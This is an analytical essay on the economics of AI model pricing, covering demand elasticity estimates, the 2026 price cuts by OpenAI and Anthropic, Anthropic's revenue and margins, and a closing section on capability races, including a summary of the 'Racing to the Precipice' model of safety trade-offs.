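| Also the model | 1.08 | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| Also each model's popularity on each day, and lasting differences between its hosts | 1.11 | 0.68 to 1.54 |

The estimate of 0.55 comes partly from comparing different models. Better models cost more and attract more customers, which hides some of the effect of price. Holding the model constant removes this problem and doubles the estimate. But a cheap host might also be more reliable, so the strictest version controls for this and other lasting differences between hosts. It compares hosts of the same model on the same day and estimates the effect of price from hosts entering, leaving or changing their prices.

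At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that cut its price slightly would take in slightly more money. The researchers nevertheless read the result as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. Much of the business a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts, so if the elasticity is barely above one for a single host, it should be well below one for the market. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to the long run, because companies take time to adopt AI and use has grown enormously as prices have fallen from year to year.

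The reasoning is sound, but the estimate is shaky. OpenRouter customers can let its routing software choose a host, partly by price, so some of the measured response to price reflects the software's rules rather than customers' decisions. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, because a closed model usually costs the same from every seller. Customers who already pay far more for a closed model may care less about price.

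Hosts don't set prices at random either. A host that has just lost a large customer may cut its price to fill idle chips. Low prices then coincide with low sales, which makes customers look less responsive to price than they are. A host that improved its service and cut its price in the same week would bias the estimate the other way. The researchers say they can't fully remove this problem.

There is another reason to doubt that the 1.11 elasticity holds beyond a few days. A host that faced it permanently would make the most profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost, and such a markup is hard to believe when many companies compete to sell the same model. Many customers probably switch hosts weeks after a price change, too late for daily comparisons to detect. If one host's long-run elasticity is much higher than 1.11, the estimate doesn't usefully limit how high the market's long-run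 elasticity could be.

### A flat line through 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter's records seem to show an even weaker response. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens. It plotted each model's total use against the average price customers paid after discounts for text the model had already processed. Along the trend line, a model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. If the line were treated as a demand curve, the elasticity would be 0.05 to 0.07.

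The line compares different models, so it isn't a demand curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, about 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open model that cost 5 cents, and Claude had roughly 9,000 times as much use. Raising Qwen's price would not have made people use it more. The line has the same flaw as the 0.55 estimate, with even fewer controls.

Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not try to analyze causes, yet they call demand inelastic. They also see some evidence of a Jevons effect in cheap, fast models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which customers built into many products. Their data can't establish either claim. The plot shows that price alone explains little about which models people choose, since many customers paid about $2 per million tokens when popular alternatives cost less than 40 cents.

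They expect price to matter more as models become more alike. That would make demand more elastic for each developer but not for the industry. Each developer would have more reason to cut prices, but developers as a group would be no more likely to make up the lost revenue through extra sales.

### The case that better algorithms raise spending

An essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that more efficient algorithms will increase spending on computing. The argument doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. This has often happened with water, but better fuel economy has mostly just saved drivers money, so neither case settles what will happen with AI.

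In this argument, better algorithms count as a fall in the price of AI. At the time, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level was shrinking about threefold a year. Whether buyers then spend more on AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they replace other things with AI when it gets cheaper. If it is above one, AI's share of total spending grows as its price falls. In the standard model, where buyers divide a fixed budget and this elasticity is constant, that condition is equivalent to a price elasticity above one, which means that spending on AI rises when its price falls, so the condition restates the question without answering it.

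The essay gives two reasons to expect a high elasticity. First, better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. According to the essay, DeepSeek-V3's main innovations should work at the largest scales too, whereas distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, mainly helps others catch up. Second, companies can use AI in place of labour and other inputs, so they buy more of it when it becomes cheaper or better.

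Only the argument about labour bears directly on revenue. A developer that builds a bigger training cluster recovers the expense only if customers pay more for the resulting model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending goes to serving customers, so this growth is weak evidence about demand at lower prices.

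As evidence, the essay points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors were also betting on what future models would be able to do.

The essay's own history of computers suggests that demand can be elastic for decades and then become inelastic. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Computing hardware's share of GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. A price war among AI developers could likewise do them little harm in the early years but cost them a lot of revenue later.

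Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this pattern by taking over human work, and the forecast depends on that premise. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on hardware has room to grow a hundredfold. If AI keeps learning new kinds of work, companies have a reason to move money from wages to AI. If progress stopped at chatbots, the author would expect cheaper computing to reduce total spending once the market was full.

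### Capability gets cheaper while the average token does not

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

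The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. That explanation would fit the argument about competition, but Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that Roodman and Bye didn't test it.

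Other estimates vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a GPT-4-level model fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year, but they measured the price of input tokens, not the cost of answering a question. All these figures track the cheapest model at a given level of performance. As Pplware notes, customers don't keep switching to the cheapest model, so they save less.

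OpenRouter customers paid about the same per token throughout 2025. Demirer and colleagues divided what these customers would have spent at listed prices by the number of tokens. Input stayed close to $1 per million tokens, and output moved between about $2 and $4 without a clear trend. These averages leave out discounts for reused text, so customers actually paid somewhat less.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing a much steeper drop, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. The Morningstar data probably measures something other than the average price paid, because $17 is several times what the average OpenRouter customer paid even for output in early 2025.

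Meanwhile, revenue rose sharply. Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give the clearest record, because OpenAI has filed only confidentially. The annual figures below appear in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025.

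| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 13.1 |

### How all three can be true

The price of a given level of capability can fall while the average price per token stays flat, if customers keep moving to better models. Revenue then grows with the number of tokens sold. Suppose a company buys a billion tokens a year from the best available model at $2 per million. A year later, an equally good model costs a thirteenth as much, but the company still pays $2 per million if it switches to a new, better model.

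| What the company does in the second year | Price per million tokens | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the old capability and the same number of tokens | $0.15 | $154 |
| Moves to the best model and buys the same number of tokens | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Moves to the best model and buys five times as many tokens | $2.00 | $10,000 |

In the last row, the company pays the same price per token as before and its bill is five times as high, even though the price of what it used to buy has fallen sharply.

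Many customers did switch to better models. According to Demirer and colleagues, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model rated 0.30 on an index of benchmark scores in January 2025, and from one rated 0.44 by the end of the year. The best models were rated above 0.7, but nine out of ten tokens still came from models rated no higher than about 0.6.

Better models also tend to use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason at greater length. Agents add to this cost by taking many steps for each request.

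Existing customers account for much of Anthropic's growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. If that figure covers the same period as the thirteenfold growth in total revenue, these customers brought in about 70% of the new total.

### Why growth doesn't prove that demand is elastic

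Fast growth at falling prices looks like a Jevons effect. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* argues that cheaper AI could increase use enough to support the revenues investors expect. It includes a chart of data from the payments company Ramp, which shows that AI spending per employee rose by nearly 50% in July 2026 among the heaviest-spending 1% of firms. But OpenAI didn't cut the price of Luna until July 30, so that cut can't explain the rise.

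The average price per token hardly changed in 2025, so lower prices can't have caused most of the growth. Customers bought more because the models improved, more people knew how to use them, and software companies built products around them. These changes would have raised sales even if no developer had cut prices. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter.

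The price of capability did fall, which makes elastic demand more plausible. Suppose the price falls 13-fold in a year and a developer's revenue rises 13-fold. Several elasticities fit these numbers, depending on how much demand would have grown at a constant price.

| Price elasticity of demand | Growth in demand needed at an unchanged price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47-fold |
| 1 | 13-fold |
| 1.5 | 3.6-fold |
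| 2 | None |

A 47-fold rise in demand in one year is hard to believe, so the totals are some evidence against a very low long-run elasticity. That evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because few customers got the whole 13-fold price reduction. If the price customers effectively faced fell only threefold, an elasticity of 0.5 would require demand to grow about 23-fold. One developer can also grow by taking customers from others, which adds nothing to the industry's revenue. And some of the growth came from jobs that no earlier model could do at any price, which a demand curve for the old capability doesn't include.

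The chip shortage makes the numbers even harder to interpret, because a price change may not visibly affect the sales of a developer already at capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so some of the growth in use may have come from developers serving customers who had been waiting.

Slower revenue growth also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation, which would make lower prices more costly for the company. The slowdown could also mean that Anthropic ran short of chips or lost business to OpenAI and cheap Chinese models.

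## Price cuts by AI developers from 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek set off two rounds of price cuts before the 2026 round. In May 2024 it priced its V2 model at about $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Its Chinese competitors followed within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for its comparable model, o1. At the end of that month OpenAI launched the smaller o3-mini at $1.10 and $4.40. In June 2025 it cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80%, from about 18 times R1's price to less than four times. OpenAI said it had found a cheaper way to run the same model, and it gave the same explanation for the Luna cut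 a year later.

### The price war of 2026

Prices for top models rose in early 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, then GPT-5.5 in April at $5 and $30. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) called this the largest price increase in that series of models.

By June customers were complaining about their bills. One consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic's new Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers had saved up to 95% by using expensive models only for difficult work. Semafor also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts.

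OpenAI nevertheless announced Luna on June 26 at $1 and $6. On July 30, three weeks after launching the model, it cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20. Axios pointed out that price cuts often come months after a launch. OpenAI also cut the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20% to $2 and $12. Sol, the strongest of the three, stayed at $5 and $30. A new optional fast mode for Sol, which replaced an earlier priority service, cost twice as much. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) describes this mode as a price rise, although the standard price did not change.

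Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output. The price was due to rise to $3 and $15 on September 1, but on August 10 Anthropic made the lower price permanent. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Anthropic's newer tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. An existing customer who moved from a $3 model with the old tokenizer to a $2 model with the new one would therefore save 13% on input, even though the price per token is a third lower.

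On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of Sol by about 20% for three months. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models in September, according to a timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Some of the largest reductions were in the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model reads far more cached text than new text.

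The last column of this table gives the cost of a hypothetical coding session with 10 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 100,000 of output. The other prices are per million tokens.

| Model and date of price | New input | Output | Cached input | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June 26 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $1.80 |
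| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $9.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 22 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $3.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September 29 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 24 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $4.80 |
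| Claude Fable 5, June | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $17.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $9.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $17.00 |

The example session became 44% cheaper, although Anthropic didn't change Fable's headline prices. Woolf estimates a saving of 70% to 75%, assuming that cached text makes up nearly the whole bill. In the example session, cached text makes up 97% of the tokens but only 59% of the bill, because cached tokens cost less than other tokens.

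### Where prices fell and where they held

Customers who always used OpenAI's leading standard model paid $2.50 per million input tokens in March, $5 in April and $10 in September. By the end of July, those satisfied with March's level of performance could pay much less, because Luna matched GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark index at about a thirteenth of the price, according to Tom's Hardware.

In July, the deepest cuts came where open-weight rivals were closest. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, and Luna's launch prices were more than twice and almost seven times as high. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task shows Luna ahead of that model at its reduced price, and Woolf notes that it would have been behind without the cut. Terra's nearest open rival was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at $3 and $15. Terra was already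 slightly cheaper, so a small cut was enough to put it well below K3's price. Sol had no open-weight equivalent, and its price didn't change.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had extended their price cuts to Sol and Opus. Open-weight models had also improved by then, and TechCentral.ie reported in October that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other, and released GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the same day. The September prices alone can't show how much of the pressure on each company came from Chinese models and how much came from the other company.

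Large companies were slower to look for cheaper models. YipitData, which sells data on business spending, found early in 2026 that companies buying through the big cloud platforms were moving more of their use to expensive models. It suggested that they cared more about reliability, performance and trust in the supplier than about the lowest price.

### Why OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%

OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency. If its 20% saving on serving and its 15% gain in token generation don't overlap, the two lower the cost of a token by about 30%. That would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but it had already made those when it set Luna's launch price a month before.

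Lower costs also don't explain why the price cuts differed so much among the three models. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the engineering, in which Sol found calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel. OpenAI presented this work as making the whole GPT-5.6 family cheaper to run, but it cut one model's price by 80% and another's by 20%, and left the third unchanged.

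Rivals' prices explain that difference better. The timing of the cut is harder to explain, because DeepSeek had released V4 in April and OpenAI knew V4's price before launching Luna at $1. Google may have prompted the cut by launching two cheaper Gemini models just over a week earlier. Kimi K3 had also attracted attention for being almost as good as the leading American models at a much lower price.

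Efficiency and competition may both have contributed, since a developer's costs limit how far it can cut prices and its rivals affect how much of a saving it keeps. But if a price cut is larger than the saving, the difference comes out of the developer's margin. If Luna's input had cost 20 cents per million tokens to serve in June and 14 cents in July, OpenAI's margin would have shrunk from 80 cents to 6 cents. It would need to sell five times as many tokens to keep its revenue and about 13 times as many to keep its profit. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Luna's serving cost, so the real figures could be much better or worse.

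The price cut is less well explained as a bid for market share before a stock listing. *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (The Decoder, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late June, a month before the cut, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list. Still, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a $1 trillion valuation, and the number of ChatGPT users had stalled. Faster growth in business use would help him get that valuation, even with the listing a year away.

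Spare capacity seems unlikely too, because OpenAI was short of computing at the time. But chips are not all interchangeable. OpenAI says it matches each workload to the systems that suit it best, so it could have been short of chips for Sol while having others that were useful only for a small model.

OpenAI probably didn't cut the price to move customers from Sol to Luna. PitchBook (2026) argues that customers should compare the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. At launch, Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol, so it was already cheaper for any task on which it succeeded more than a fifth as often. After the cut, it only had to succeed more than one twenty-fifth as often. Customers who could easily check results and retry therefore had reason to choose Luna even before the cut.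 (PitchBook adds that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so cheap models save less than this formula suggests.) OpenAI would now lose 96% of its revenue per token from any customer who switched, up from 80% before the cut.

OpenAI's internal records could mostly settle why it cut Luna's price. They would show what Luna cost to serve in June and July, how many chips were idle, and which competitors OpenAI was losing customers to. Luna's later prices are public and provide some evidence. A cut meant to fill idle chips should end once demand catches up, and a promotion before a listing should end after it. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6 Luna in September at half the reduced price. That makes a temporary surplus of chips a less likely explanation, but it is consistent with both lower costs and continued pressure from rivals.

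### Different reasons for the later cuts

Anthropic made Sonnet 5's lower launch price permanent 11 days after the Luna cut. It had planned to raise the price once the launch period ended, so its own costs are unlikely to be the main reason for the change. Pressure from OpenAI and open-weight models is a more plausible reason. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it another reason to avoid losing customers.

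OpenAI's August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol was different because it was due to end after three months. More efficient software lowers costs permanently, so it would not explain a temporary discount. OpenAI may have wanted to use idle chips for a while or keep customers from leaving before GPT-6 arrived. It released GPT-6 Sol a month later at less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's original price.

Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of a lower serving cost. Anthropic said the model needed less computing power than Opus 5 and that it had set the price accordingly. The price could also have been a response to OpenAI, because a company can decide its price on the day it releases a model.

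A stock market listing could have mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI in September. Altman had by then ruled out a listing in 2026, while Anthropic planned to start marketing its shares as early as mid-October, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). But investors look at margins as well as growth, so cutting prices just before a listing is risky.

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in the third quarter that it obtained $5 billion of it under short-term deals. Anthropic therefore almost certainly had no idle chips. A shortage could be a reason to make Opus 5.5 cheaper, since every customer who switched from Opus 5 would free some chips for other customers.

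### What a price index measures

The price war also shows up in Silicon Data's index of token prices. The index fell from a peak of about $2.07 per million tokens in May to $0.97 on August 31, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*. That is a fall of 53%, a little less than the headline's figure. Park reported on the news site Forkast that the index had never been below $1 before and had dropped 8.6% in a week.

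The *LLM Token Expenditure Index* covers more than 400 models and tracks the average price that customers pay, weighted by spending. According to Salas, it falls when companies switch to cheaper models and rises when they adopt more expensive ones. It can therefore fall without any developer cutting its prices.

Suppose customers buy 20 million tokens from a model that costs $5 per million and 80 million from one that costs 50 cents. They spend $140, an average of $1.40 per million. If they move 10 million tokens to the cheaper model, they spend $95 and the average drops by 32%, to 95 cents, although neither price has changed. An average that weights each price by its share of spending falls by 23%, from $3.71 to $2.87.

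Citadel Securities noted in June, before the Luna cut, that Silicon Data's index had started to fall. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel attributed the fall to a split between the expensive models that a few technology companies buy and the cheaper ones that other businesses use. The index later fell much further, but it doesn't separate the effect of OpenAI's and Anthropic's price cuts from that of customers moving to open-weight models. The difference matters to a developer because it still earns revenue from a customer who pays a lower price, but may lose all the revenue from one who switches. Falling prices could also hurt lenders. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of data-centre bonds could be vulnerable.

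Estimates of price changes vary with the method used. YipitData found that the average price per token fell by 39% between July and December 2025, including a 44% fall on the OpenRouter marketplace as xAI and Z.ai gained customers. Demirer and colleagues found that average prices on OpenRouter were flat in 2025, but their figures leave out discounts for cached text, which may explain part of the difference.

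*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts AI prices for quality by matching 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. Prices adjusted this way have fallen much faster than those calculated by ordinary methods. But what buyers pay has stagnated even as token prices fell, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

### Anthropic's revenue and margins after the cuts

Anthropic's filing gives the best evidence of how lower prices affected a developer's revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about $600 million less than the same usage would have brought in without price reductions and discounts.

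The full effect was probably still to come, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter and Fable's lower price for cached text applied for only a month. But the $600 million includes discounts that Anthropic negotiated with individual customers, which don't appear in any list of public price cuts.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% over the same quarter. Nolan reports that the company attributed the fall largely to expensive short-term computing. Price cuts may have contributed more than the company indicated. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the extra $600 million would have raised the margin to almost 18%. That figure is an upper limit, because some customers would have bought less.

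Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, hardly changed between the first half of the year and the third quarter. Its serving costs suggest a margin of about 85% in the first half. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reported 85% for the third quarter, citing people familiar with a presentation to investors. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported a margin of −94% for 2024, which means Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar of revenue that year.

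A steady margin could mean that serving costs fell as fast as prices, but the largest price cuts came too late in the quarter to test this. The two figures may also be defined slightly differently. Gross margin leaves out most of what Anthropic spends on computing, including training. Total spending on computing and infrastructure was 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It was 58% in the third quarter. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that Anthropic told investors the short-term deals had reduced its revenue per dollar of computing. Lower prices would have had the same effect, and the published totals don't separate the two.

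Price competition is only one possible reason for Anthropic's slower growth. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that customers disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Business use of AI may also dip in the summer.

In the section of its prospectus that lists risks, Anthropic warned that models may become more alike and that its AI tools bring in "substantially all" of its revenue. TechCentral.ie contrasts Anthropic with Google and Meta, which could rely on advertising during a price war. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay even if its revenue falls. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weaker evidence than the $600 million that Anthropic reported.

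### OpenAI's revenue after the cuts

OpenAI has not published its gross margin or its revenue from Luna. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026), the company said in June that it was taking in about $2 billion a month, which would be $24 billion a year. By the end of September its annualized revenue was about $50 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the later one combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use. But OpenAI's sales growth accelerated in the third quarter, when it made its first cuts.

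OpenAI's annualized revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. The September price cuts could also have held revenue down, though the July cut could have helped raise it.

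These totals can't isolate the effect of either cut because OpenAI launched new models in the same months, its rivals changed their prices, and demand for AI was growing anyway. A better test would compare customers who got the lower price with similar customers who did not, such as companies whose contracts fixed the old price until the end of the year. OpenAI could also have introduced the cut for a random group of customers first. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether cutting Luna's price by 80% raised or lowered OpenAI's revenue.

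## Capability races and the threat of falling behind

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving customers. A developer needs a better model than its rivals to charge more than they do, and once those rivals catch up, it needs an even better one.

A cost reduction saves the developer money from the first day on every token it already sells, whereas a better model may cost billions of dollars before it earns anything. But until a rival matches the better model, the developer can charge more and win customers.

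Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, but that developers' spending on training kept rising because better models were so useful. He expected several companies to cheaply produce models as good as DeepSeek's while also spending much more on stronger ones.

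### What a lead is worth

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a month, after serving costs, while its model is the best available, and $0.5 billion a month once rivals have matched it. Each month of lead is then worth $1.5 billion, so a three-month lead is worth $4.5 billion and a two-month lead $3 billion. If the model costs $4 billion to train, a three-month lead covers the cost but a two-month lead doesn't. The lead has to last about 81 days to break even.

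This assumes that a developer without the new model would still earn $0.5 billion a month. If its remaining customers left because it had fallen behind, it would earn nothing. The table compares the choices over the six months before the next generation of models arrives.

| Choice | Earned over six months | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model, three-month lead | $7.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
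| Build the model, two-month lead | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Don't build it, remaining customers stay | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Don't build it, remaining customers leave | $0 | $0 |

If the lead would last only two months, the developer should build the model only if it would otherwise lose more than a third of its remaining business. Its profit is then $1 billion lower than if it had done nothing and its customers had stayed, but its revenue is higher with the new model than without it. A capability race can therefore raise a developer's revenue while lowering its profit, unlike a price war with inelastic demand, which reduces revenue.

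### How long a lead lasts

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

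The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows every day until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of open models. In the example, a lead that long would be worth $3.2 billion, less than the model's $4 billion cost. Kimi K3, released earlier in 2026, was 95 days behind, a lead that would be worth $4.7 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

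The lead is longer for customers who won't use Chinese models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) draws on conversations with several people whose organizations ruled out these models for branding or compliance reasons. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

Other measures give longer gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. The estimates rest on different tests, so comparing them can't show whether the gap is growing.

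A closed rival can end a lead much sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day.

A long lead is worth little if most customers don't need the best model. The research firm RedMonk judged that open-weight models had become good enough for practical work by July 2026 at the latest, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's growth. Fable 5.1's two-month lead may therefore have been worth much less, relative to the size of the market, than the same lead would have been in early 2025.

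### Spending that cancels out

When several developers compete for the same lead, much of their spending cancels out. Economists often describe this with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock, in which each firm's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend S and the prize is worth V, its expected profit is:

V × x/(x + S) − x

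The firm spends more until another dollar adds only a dollar's worth of winning chances. With n equal rivals, each ends up spending:

V(n − 1)/n²

Four developers competing for a lead worth $8 billion would each spend $1.5 billion, or $6 billion in total. That is three-quarters of the prize, and each developer would expect a profit of $0.5 billion. Total spending would be half the prize with two developers and 90% with ten.

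If the four developers agreed to halve their spending, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to $1.25 billion. But a developer that broke the agreement and spent about $2 billion would raise its chance to 47% and its expected profit to $1.76 billion. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms lose profit by spending too much rather than by charging too little.

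A better training method doesn't help developers as a group. Suppose it lets each of them do twice as much useful research per dollar. Customers get better models, but each developer still has the same share of the total effort and so still spends $1.5 billion. A developer that refused the method would win less often, so they all adopt it.

The model overstates the waste in one respect, because a better AI system can also do work that no earlier system could, so developers' spending can enlarge the prize they are competing for. AI developers in second place also still have customers, whereas the losers in the model get nothing, so the relevant prize is the difference between leading and following.

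### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can also try to win by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this with a model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where a team is just as happy if another team wins safely, to 1, where it considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

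If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, each chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = μ/(n × e)

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. A larger μ reduces it, because teams then win more often through skill than by cutting corners.

Information can increase the danger too. When every team knows every team's skill and enmity is at its maximum, the leader can adopt only as much safety as its lead in skill over the second team. If it adopted more, the second team could win by taking fewer precautions. That lead is often small. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

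| Teams | No team's skill is known | Every team's skill is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Four | 75% | 80% |
| Ten | 90% | 91% |

Adding teams to the race can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds losing (an e of 0.05), going from two teams to five lowers that chance from 37% to 31%. The best of five teams is usually more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win.

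The model has a single race with one final winner. Commercial developers compete again every few months, so losing one round harms them less, as long as they can pay for the next.

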